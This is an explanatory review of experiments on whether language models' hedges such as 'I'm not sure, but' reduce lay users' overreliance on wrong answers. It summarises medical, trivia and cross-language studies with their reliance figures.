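# Do expressions of uncertainty stop lay users from relying too much on language models?

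## What is a hedge meant to do for someone who cannot judge the answer?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, and so do many search engines. Their answers are usually fluent, and wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones. This is a particular problem for lay users, who lack the knowledge to judge an answer by its content. One proposed remedy is the hedge, a word or phrase such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but" that lowers the speaker's stated commitment to a claim. A hedge on a doubtful answer is meant to make lay users rely on it less.

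In July 2023 researchers asked Microsoft's search assistant, Copilot in Bing, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for treating acne. The FDA has not, but the reply began "Yes, Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne". It added that the drug mainly treats heart failure and high blood pressure and that doctors sometimes prescribe it for acne. It ended with four links, one of which led only to a page of Bing search results. Most of the reply is sound, because doctors do prescribe the drug for acne without that approval, but the error is a regulatory detail that a person with acne has no way of spotting.

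Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this reply in an experiment on hedging, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They wrote a second version that replaced "Yes" with "I'm not sure, but it seems like" and was otherwise identical. The new opening is a first-person hedge, while "It's not clear, but" would be a general one. The original is close to what researchers call a plain statement, because apart from "Yes" it has no words of certainty or doubt about its claim. The hedged version gives readers a warning about the answer but no more information about spironolactone.

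Other devices address the same problem. Abstention ("I don't know") leaves the user with no answer to accept, whereas a hedged reply still supplies one. Numerical confidence ("70% likely") is more precise than words, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which people, including experts, often misread numbers and find verbal expressions more intuitive. A fixed disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears under every answer, so it cannot show which ones are wrong, though it may slow users down. Source links let users check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that links lowered reliance on wrong answers and raised it on right ones in an experiment with 308 participants. They also warn that users may take a link as a sign of credibility without opening it.

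### Overreliance and underreliance

A user relies on an answer when they act on it, even if they feel uneasy about it. They may act on the answer or not, and the answer may be true or false, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

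Researchers define "appropriate reliance" in different ways. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition, agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the literature has not defined the idea well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, uses a stricter definition that requires people to be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts all 100, the user ends up with 80 right answers. That may be far better than guessing, but the user has only complied with the system and has overrelied on it 20 times.

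*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, so overreliance means trusting the AI where it does worse than the person would have. A doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis underrelies, and the patient may die as a result. Lay users would often do much worse alone than with the model. Someone who would otherwise toss a coin to answer a question about spironolactone does better, on average, by accepting every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time. A hedge is useful to this person only if it gives them some reason to treat the model's wrong answers differently from its right ones. A hedge that only makes them warier of every answer reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

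Underreliance also happens in practice. The University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which advice improved people's decisions less than it could have, partly because they consistently gave their own judgment too much weight.

### How experiments measure reliance

In many experiments, participants see a question and the model's answer, then submit their own answer, a set-up borrowed from older research on human advice. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the two answers match. Agreement overstates reliance because people sometimes reach the same answer unaided. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who never saw the system's answers still matched them about 58% of the time. Comparing agreement between groups is therefore more informative than looking at one group's agreement alone.

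A cleaner method is to ask for a first answer before showing the model's. Researchers can then count how often participants switch to the model's answer. For numerical estimates they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 100 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of one third. This method only works if the person has a first answer to give. Kim and colleagues did not use it because they deliberately picked questions that participants could not answer on their own. The same difficulty arises in any study of lay users.

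Researchers also track whether participants open the sources. In the same experiment, participants clicked a link on 31 to 35% of questions, depending on the group, but on 64 to 72% of questions they said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have read only the list of links. One participant said that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough reason to believe the answer.

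Questionnaires about trust are even easier to run, but they measure less directly whether people accept wrong answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. A drop in trust ratings after a hedge therefore doesn't show that people have stopped accepting wrong answers.

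Any measure of reliance can mislead unless researchers split the results by whether the model was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it did not measurably help participants tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

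All of this assumes that an answer is simply right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often give partly right replies, and that users may accept one part and doubt another. The spironolactone reply is an example. But most of the evidence on hedging comes from short factual questions, whose answers are easy to score.

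### What people do with wrong answers that carry no hedge

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments that give a sense of how strongly a ready answer can influence people. Across them, 3,132 participants each faced six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer. For example, Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears a crown braid, but the model's replies described finger waves, buns over the ears or loose waves.

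In this design, deferring to the model was nearly always a mistake, so that deferring could not be excused as a reasonable bet. When a model is usually right, deferring to it is sensible, and nobody can tell whether a person who defers has stopped thinking or has made a reasonable bet.

In Study 1a participants could query the model live. Because the tool failed on about a tenth of requests, the later studies used three stored replies per question, all stated without hedging. One of the eighteen replies, a green turtle, was in fact acceptable under the researchers' answer key. Participants chose whether to see a reply, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically. Studies 2 to 4 also offered some participants ten cents for each right answer, with ten cents deducted for each wrong one and no gain or loss for declining to answer.

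| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

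The "I don't know" columns include blank and nonsense entries. A tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer, so the figures measure how often participants abstained but not how often they hedged.

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. Among participants with no money at stake, pooled across the studies, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and there these participants' average rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The fall in correct answers is perhaps more troubling, because it means that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some participants must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have reached. By contrast, Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward a human adviser's advice.

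Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. Paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones (4.9 times out of six against 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 against 5.3 in Study 3), and those with access to AI got more answers right. Paid participants with AI also declined to answer a little more often in Studies 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined, but none of the three studies supported this. Deference was still expensive. On the Study 3 averages, a paid participant with AI lost about six cents per question, compared with roughly half a cent for one without.

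These numbers do not estimate how often people go wrong in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose a weak model. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question (which car a character drives in an Italian comedy) but were frequently right on the others. The experiments did not test whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the advice is mostly good. No group saw hedged replies either, so the experiments don't show whether hedging would help. They do give some reason to think a remedy is possible, since people readily said "I don't know" when they had no AI answer, and a payment of ten cents made them slightly more willing to say it when they had one.

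### The four links

For a hedge to protect a lay user, four things have to happen:

1. The model has some signal of its own likely error.
2. Its words carry that signal.
3. The user reads the words as conveying that degree of doubt.
4. The user then does something better than accepting the answer.

The signal in the first link is usually the model's internal confidence, which is the probability that its answer is right. Researchers can estimate this from the model's output probabilities or by asking it the same question many times. The signal needs to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right, for example. It also needs good discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model had answered "Yes" to the spironolactone question every time, with high probability, the signal would have shown no uncertainty to express to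 the user.

A model can also fail to express uncertainty that is evident when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For example, it may answer "Yes" without a hedge even though it gives that answer only six times in ten. In early measurements, models' verbal expressions of doubt were poorly calibrated.

Once a model has hedged, the outcome depends on the reader. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers describes a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know", which he and his colleagues call the calibration gap. One user might discount "I'm not sure" as politeness or legal caution. Another might understand it and still have no easy alternative to accepting the answer. Opening a source, asking a pharmacist and leaving the question unsettled are all better than accepting a wrong answer, but each takes effort or patience. Marcoccia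 and colleagues' participants mostly did not choose the last option, even though it carried no penalty.

A hedge works only if all four links hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%. This also limits what a single experiment can establish. When researchers write the hedges themselves, as Kim and colleagues did, they test the user's half of the chain but not whether a real model would have hedged in the right place. A benchmark that compares a model's wording with its errors tests the model's half, without any users.

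## Do people follow wrong answers less often when a model says it is unsure?

The most direct test is the experiment that used the spironolactone reply. Kim and colleagues ran it in September 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which left them little room to search for a favorable result afterwards. Of the 656 people who finished, they excluded 252 under rules they had also set in advance, leaving 404.

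Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, which popular search engines did not answer directly, and could use any resources they liked. The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups:

- The control group (104 people) saw replies from "AI system A", a fictional search engine, with no hedges.
- The first-person group (92) saw the same replies, but half of them opened with a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I would guess".
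- The general group (94) also saw the same replies, and half of them opened with a phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like".
- The no-AI group (114) saw no replies and did not know that the system existed.

The replies came from Copilot, which had answered four of the eight questions wrongly. The correct answer was "yes" for four questions and "no" for the other four. A participant who always agreed with Copilot, or always answered "yes", would therefore get half the questions right, the same as the average score from random guessing.

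The researchers also chose at random which replies carried a hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. A participant who rejected every hedged answer would have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. Random hedging would be undesirable in a real model, but it let the researchers measure the effect of the wording alone.

### Accuracy overall and on the system's errors

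| Group | Correct, all questions | Correct, system wrong | Correct, system right | Agreed with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no hedges) | 63.9% | 33.0% | 88.5% | 80.9% |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 47.8% | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| General hedges | 67.9% | 40.1% | 88.7% | 77.6% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 64.7% | 77.9% | 58.4% |

These percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the two middle columns do not average exactly to the first.

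First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine percentage points over the control group, which was statistically significant. General hedges raised it by four points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came on questions that the system got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one of these questions wrong had given the system's answer, and the error rate on them is also the rate of overreliance. Participants followed 67% of the wrong answers in the control group, 60% in the general group and 52% in the first-person group. On the questions that the system got right, accuracy was around 90% in all three groups.

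People followed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, which is what a designer would hope for. But the experiment does not provide enough evidence to conclude that first-person hedges work.

Kim and colleagues' registered plan did not include splitting the results by whether the system was right, so that analysis is exploratory. It also rests on only four wrong answers, and people might have found another four easier or harder to doubt. The overall gain in accuracy is better supported because the researchers had planned that comparison.

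The ranking of the two styles is also uncertain. First-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges and general hedges did not, but when the researchers compared the two styles directly, the difference in accuracy was not significant. General hedges may be less effective, or the difference may be due to chance.

### General caution, or attention to the hedged answer?

A third reason for doubt comes from within the two hedging groups. Only half of the replies they saw were hedged, so Kim and colleagues could compare how each group treated hedged and unhedged answers.

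| Correct answers | System wrong, no hedge | System wrong, hedge | System right, no hedge | System right, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 43.6% | 52.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| General group | 32.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Control group | 33.0% | – | 88.5% | – |

When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, both groups saw the same text, but the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, against 33.0% in the control group. Hedging the wrong answer raised the first-person group's accuracy by only about eight more points. Much of the benefit therefore looks like general caution. After seeing a few hedged answers, people seem to have become warier of everything the system produced.

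The general group, by contrast, treated unhedged wrong answers just as the control group did. Hedging raised their accuracy by 15 points when the answer was wrong but lowered it by 12 points when the answer was right. Their agreement rate fell significantly, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop from 79.5% to 73.4% was not significant.

So the style that improved overall accuracy less had the larger effect on the answers that contained it. One possible reason is that participants were more likely to attribute first-person hedges to the system's own limitations, which would apply to its other answers too. But the subgroups in this exploratory analysis are small, so the difference between the styles could disappear in a larger sample.

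General caution is useful when a system is wrong half the time. But if the hedges worked by making people more cautious in general, a single prominent warning at the start might have worked as well as hedges on individual answers. The experiment did not test this, because none of the four groups received such a warning.

Across right and wrong answers combined, people were about as accurate when the answer was hedged as when it was not (75.7% against 73.6% in the first-person group, and 70.3% against 69.4% in the general group). Doubting right answers mostly cancelled out the gains from doubting wrong ones. This is about what one would expect if the system were right half the time and its hedges were placed at random.

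### What people did instead of accepting

Participants in the first-person group said they based their final answer on the system's reply for 73.2% of unhedged replies but only 57.4% of hedged ones. They reported doing their own internet search for 23.0% of unhedged replies and 34.1% of hedged ones. The general group also reported using the system's reply less when it was hedged, and they spent longer on those questions (2.23 minutes against 1.84). In written comments, 13 participants mentioned that hedges prompted them to search for themselves, and 11 mentioned that hedges prompted them to use the links.

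Some of this evidence is self-reported. The researchers also recorded clicks on the system's links, and participants in the first-person group did not click more often when an answer included a hedge. They may have used a search engine instead, as several participants described, but the study did not track outside searches directly.

The people with no AI searched the internet on 93% of questions and took about half a minute less per question than the control group. On the questions where the system erred, they got 64.7% right, compared with 47.8% for the first-person group. Hedges recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost because of the system's wrong answers.

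The system in this experiment was right only half the time, so the result doesn't mean that people are generally better off without AI. If people kept treating right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, they would do better with the unhedged system than without AI once it was right about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the system would need to be right only about 58% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because people would surely adjust as they noticed a system getting better or worse. They suggest that hedges make a mediocre system less harmful and matter less as errors become rare. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same calculation puts users' accuracy at 86% with first-person hedges and 83% without.

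Kim and colleagues are cautious about generalising. Participants answered somebody else's medical questions in a single session of about twenty minutes. People worried about their own symptoms might check more carefully, or might more readily accept the answer they were hoping for. People who use a system every day may also stop noticing its hedges, which researchers could not observe in one session.

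### A similar experiment with scores and highlights

The nearest thing to a replication changed the form of the warning. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions adapted from the same public collection, with replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that were again right on four. One group saw plain replies. The other three saw the same replies with the model's uncertainty displayed in one of these ways:

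- a single score for the whole reply, drawn as a red bar
- a diagram of the argument, with a score for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the reply | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
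| Shaded words | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Word shading made people agree with the model more often overall (73.0% compared with 67.4%), although a warning is meant to reduce agreement. People who saw the diagram of scored steps checked answers less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and ran fewer web searches. One of them said the tool had already summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

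The result counts against the idea that any display of uncertainty will make people more careful, but it is weaker evidence against hedges in words. The model generated its own scores, and the researchers deliberately left them unchanged, knowing that models often report high confidence in wrong answers. A small red bar under a wrong answer is closer to a reassurance than to a hedge. The study could also easily have missed an effect the size of the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where first-person hedges changed the odds that someone agrees with the AI by a factor of about 1.4. With 48 people per group, the researchers had planned to detect a doubling of those odds.

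The group with no display accepted 52% of wrong answers, about the same as the first-person group in the earlier experiment and well below the 67% in that experiment's control group. Its members had at least an undergraduate degree and some experience with language models, and they saw a search panel next to the reply. Many participants, including some who saw no uncertainty display, wrote that they had checked because they knew AI makes mistakes. If first-person hedges helped in 2023 largely by making people more cautious in general, they may do less for users who are already cautious.

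### First impressions of a single answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a much larger experiment. It recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly, with quotas to match the wider population. In June 2025, each participant looked for at least 30 seconds at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about a physics calculation, the dose of a blood pressure drug (labetalol), or how to care for a snake plant. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of the correct 100 mg.

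Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence. This was a text label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the reply plus icons for its sources. The low-confidence sentence for the plant question was "Not many sources list these same instructions", followed by advice to double-check. Participants then rated the reply's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate") before learning whether it was right.

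Ratings averaged 3.77 for replies with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence signal. With so many participants, the 0.15-point gap is clearly not due to chance, but the signal accounted for under 1% of the variation in ratings. This comparison was between expressions of doubt and expressions of confidence, so the gap between a hedge and a plain statement would probably be even smaller.

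Whether the reply was correct made almost the same difference (3.77 for correct replies and 3.62 for incorrect ones). This confirms that most participants could not judge the content, even for the physics problem, where the incorrect reply multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. They were lay users in the relevant sense, and a direct signal of low confidence still had little effect on them.

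The effect of the confidence signal did not depend significantly on the topic, the format or whether the reply was correct. A low-confidence signal lowered belief in correct replies about as much as in incorrect ones, and expressing confidence in a sentence worked no better than using labels or percentages. People's ratings of whether the chatbot had provided enough information to evaluate the reply were also nearly the same with high confidence (3.43) and low confidence (3.39).

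### Why the two experiments may differ

The obvious explanation is that one experiment measured behaviour and the other opinions. A yes-or-no choice can exaggerate a small change in belief. A slight drop in confidence could lead someone who is 55% inclined to accept an answer to reject it, but might not lower their rating by a whole point on a five-point scale. Warren and colleagues suggest a related reason, that their participants had little cause to attend to the signal because they had no decision to make.

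This explanation can't be complete, because Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, and theirs changed more. On a five-point scale of confidence in the system's answer, the first-person group rated unhedged answers 3.88 and hedged answers 3.44, while the general group rated them 3.95 and 3.65. These gaps are two to three times the size of the one in the screenshot experiment. The questions on the two scales were not identical, but both measured roughly how much people believed what they had read. Researchers at UC Irvine also found that phrases such as "I am not sure" strongly affected people's confidence in a model's answers.

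Repetition may explain more. Participants in the medical experiment saw eight replies, so those in the hedging groups could compare a reply that opened with "I'm not sure, but" with an earlier one that opened with a flat "Yes". A person who sees a single low-confidence label can't tell whether the chatbot attaches it to one answer in fifty or to all of them.

Whether readers can look things up also matters. A hedge can lower confidence directly, because the reader believes it, or indirectly, by prompting the reader to check the answer and find a source that contradicts it. People looking at a screenshot couldn't look anything up, so a hedge could only affect them directly. In the medical experiment, participants could use the internet while rating their confidence, so some of the drop may reflect what they found online.

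The form of the warning may also explain why the results differ, though the evidence is mixed. In the screenshot experiment, three of the four signals came from the interface around the reply, and the fourth was a remark about sources, close to what this field calls a general hedge. No participant saw a chatbot open with "I'm not sure". The position of the warning differed too. In the medical experiment the hedge came before the answer, while in the screenshots the low-confidence signal generally came after it, when readers may already have made up their minds. But if sentences were much more effective than labels, the remark about sources should have stood out from the other three signals, and it did not.

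No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes. The two results are still compatible. A hedge seems to have little effect on people's passing impressions, and more when they have to commit to an answer and can check it first. The screenshot experiment may be the better guide to lay users who read one reply quickly and move on.

### Can a model sound too unsure?

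*Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) compared degrees of doubt, whereas the two experiments above compared some doubt with none. In it, 156 people played a version of Codenames, a game in which players use clues to guess words, with simulated help from a language model. The advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, with phrases ranging from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Medium uncertainty had the best results on every measure, including players' trust, satisfaction and performance in the game, whether or not the advice was accurate.

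So more doubt is not always better. A model that sounds very unsure of everything may be as unhelpful as one that sounds sure of everything. But in the Codenames study, moderately hedged advice earned more trust than confident advice, even when the advice was poor. Kim and colleagues had warned that hedging might make a system seem more trustworthy than it is, and so increase overreliance. Their own participants did not respond that way, but they were looking up facts, while the Codenames players were choosing between plausible guesses.

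The game also differs from the lay user's problem in that players can judge for themselves whether a suggested word fits the clue. Tentative advice may help by encouraging them to do so. Somebody asking about spironolactone can't judge the answer that way and needs an outside source to check it.

In a small pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether hedges lead people to check an answer's source. They gave six adults quiz questions with answers from a chatbot. Half of the answers included "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened its source. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. When they opened it, they adopted 58% of answers if the source supported the answer and 16% if the source was irrelevant.

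A hedge is supposed to set off that sequence of events, but six people are far too few to show that it does. The effect on final decisions was also much smaller than the effect on checking. Hedges lowered adoption from 60% to 50% when the source was irrelevant, and from 63% to 57% when it supported the answer. That is about ten fewer adoptions out of 120 hedged answers. Sohn and colleagues reported adoption by whether the source supported the answer, not by whether the answer was true. Rejecting an answer because its source is irrelevant is sensible, but some of the rejected answers may have been right.

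### Hedges in real conversations

People in experiments know that researchers are watching, and they often have to state how confident they are after each answer, which may itself encourage reflection. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for the same behaviour in ordinary use by analysing 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of chats that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to take part.

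A language model sorted the users' messages. Messages that asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") counted as checking, those that disputed the answer or offered a correction counted as challenging, and those that just carried on counted as accepting. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim and the user had engaged with it, 28.7% of replies checked or challenged the answer.

Users were only slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it contained uncertain wording. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked an unhedged answer for every 70 who accepted it, about 11 would check a hedged answer for every 70 who accepted it. These figures adjust for topic, answer length, the model and the point in the conversation.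 Explicit suggestions to verify the answer were associated with somewhat larger increases, to 1.23 times for checking and 1.24 times for challenging.

In conversations about technical problems, checking was again slightly more common after uncertain wording (1.08), but challenging was less common (0.86). Perhaps uncertain wording leads users to ask a question instead of contradicting the chatbot. Some users are also more sceptical than others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 70% of the answers or more.

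This is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult or disputed topics, where users would ask more questions anyway. If so, the true effect is even smaller. But the records don't include what users do outside the conversation. A user who reads "I'm not sure" and opens a search engine looks the same as one who accepted the answer, and participants in the medical experiment most often described searching elsewhere. The records also don't identify which answers were wrong, so it's unclear whether those were the ones users questioned.

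The hedges also differed. Biswas and Lin searched for uncertain wording anywhere in an answer and found it in 62% of Grok's answers. A "may" or "possibly" in the middle of a long reply is much easier to overlook than an opening "I'm not sure, but", particularly if most replies contain a hedge.

### What the experiments agree on

When expressions of doubt had a measurable effect on factual questions, they usually made people more cautious, but most of the overreliance remained. First-person hedges in the medical experiment reduced overreliance the most, yet participants there still followed about half of the system's wrong answers, including 48% of those with a hedge.

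Across the experiments, such warnings also did not, by themselves, help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Low-confidence signals lowered belief in correct and incorrect screenshots alike. Scores and highlights did not significantly change how well people distinguished good medical answers from bad. Randomly placed hedges made people doubt some right answers along with the wrong ones.

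## What do readers take a hedge, or its absence, to mean?

Some people who followed hedged wrong answers in the medical experiment may have missed the warning, while others may have understood it and followed the answer anyway. One way to tell these cases apart is to show people the hedge without an answer.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's wording affects whether people rely on it. The researchers collected the phrases that nine language models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Claude, produced when asked to say how certain they were. They then gave 25 people in the United States 106 hard questions about capital cities, such as Palau's. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later. They never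 saw the answer and probably didn't know it themselves, so they had little to go on except the wording.

On average, participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time after strengtheners and just under 10% of the time after hedges. Individual phrases covered the whole range:

| Opening words | Relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
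| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |
| I know it's | 100% |

People understand a strong hedge. Only one participant in 25 relied on Marvin after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figures for single phrases are rough, though, because each participant accounts for four percentage points. Reliance was 20% after "I'm not confident, maybe it's", but 0% and 8% after "I am not confident, maybe it's", which the researchers listed twice.

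People followed hedged answers far more often in the medical experiment than in the Marvin test, and effort may explain this better than comprehension. Marvin's users could promise to look something up later, which took no effort. In the medical experiment, people had to do the searching themselves, and a fluent paragraph with links followed the hedge. The hedges there also had a softer second half, such as "but it seems like", which may have reduced the doubt they conveyed. In the Marvin test, people relied on answers with "It seems likely it's" 52% of the time.

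### Plain statements read as confident ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested plain statements such as "The answer is". Participants relied on these 86% of the time, compared with 84% for "Undoubtedly it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". A model that rarely hedges therefore comes across as highly confident, even if it never says it is sure. Training it to stop saying "I'm certain" would change little, because readers would rely on the plain answer almost as much. The researchers recommend that models hedge unprompted and use plain statements only for answers they are confident about.

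That advice could lead readers to take answers without a hedge as guaranteed. The ratings that Kim and colleagues collected show little sign of this. Both groups that saw hedges were about as confident in unhedged answers as the control group, which saw no hedges. Perhaps readers already took unhedged answers as confident, so seeing hedges on other answers did not make them more confident in these.

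### The same phrase means different things to different people

Readers disagreed most about phrases of medium strength. After "I think it's", 11 people relied on Marvin and 14 did not. Zhou and colleagues warn that heavy use of such phrases could confuse more than it clarifies. People also responded very differently to near-synonyms. Six relied on Marvin after "It is probable it's", while 17 did after "It is likely it's".

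Even intelligence professionals have disagreed about what a hedge meant in their own organisation's document. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked members of the office's board what they thought it meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (Collins, 2018, *How likely is "likely"?*).

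Kent (1964) argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that analysts should use a few key expressions of odds consistently, but his attempt to attach numbers to words did not prevail. In a CIA survey that Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, respondents generally agreed on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but disagreed considerably about other expressions.

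Since the 1980s, psychologists including David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten have studied how people interpret phrases that express uncertainty. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. As a group, people rank the phrases in a consistent order, but individuals vary considerably in the probability they assign to each one. A reader's interpretation can also depend on who is speaking and how serious the event is.

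Belem and colleagues showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how likely Maria thought it was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Readers couldn't check the statements, so their answers should reflect the phrase rather than their own knowledge. Across 14 phrases, two people picked at random would give the same number about 18% of the time. But a typical person's average for a phrase was about nine points from the group's average. Readers can therefore get a rough idea of a speaker's doubt from a phrase, but a model probably can't use words to convey the difference between 70% and 80%.

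The researchers gave the same task to ten language models. Seven, including GPT-4 and Gemini, matched the most common human readings better than individual people did on average. So even in 2024, several models could predict fairly well how strong a phrase would sound to most readers.

The models did worse when the statement was a checkable fact. They gave the same phrase a higher number if the statement was true than if it was false, and for "possible" the gap was about 50 points. People's readings shifted much less. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". The headline about human activity causing climate change began "Scientists Conclude", while the one about vaccination causing autism began "Study Suggests Possible Link". Both headlines were closer to the truth than the passages. But the same tendency could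 mislead a lay user who asks a chatbot to summarise a doctor's letter, because the summary may express the chatbot's degree of doubt instead of the doctor's.

### Hedges in other languages

Most of this evidence comes from English speakers in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a similar test on people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each language pair. Everyone answered 30 questions in each of their two languages, which made it possible to compare how the same person read both.

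French and German hedges had much the same effect as English ones. In Japanese, participants relied more on answers that expressed either confidence or doubt. Linguists had already found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which would give readers a reason to discount them.

Models also hedge more in some languages than in others. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, about 59% of its expressions in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. A Japanese speaker may therefore see many more hedges but take less warning from each. English speakers could also come to take less warning from each hedge if a chatbot hedged most of its answers.

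The researchers also calculated an "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people relied on strengtheners by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Because it covers only strongly worded answers, it doesn't show whether Japanese speakers follow more wrong answers overall. Reliance rates also vary between studies. These bilingual participants relied on English strengtheners 66% of the time, compared with 89% in the earlier test.

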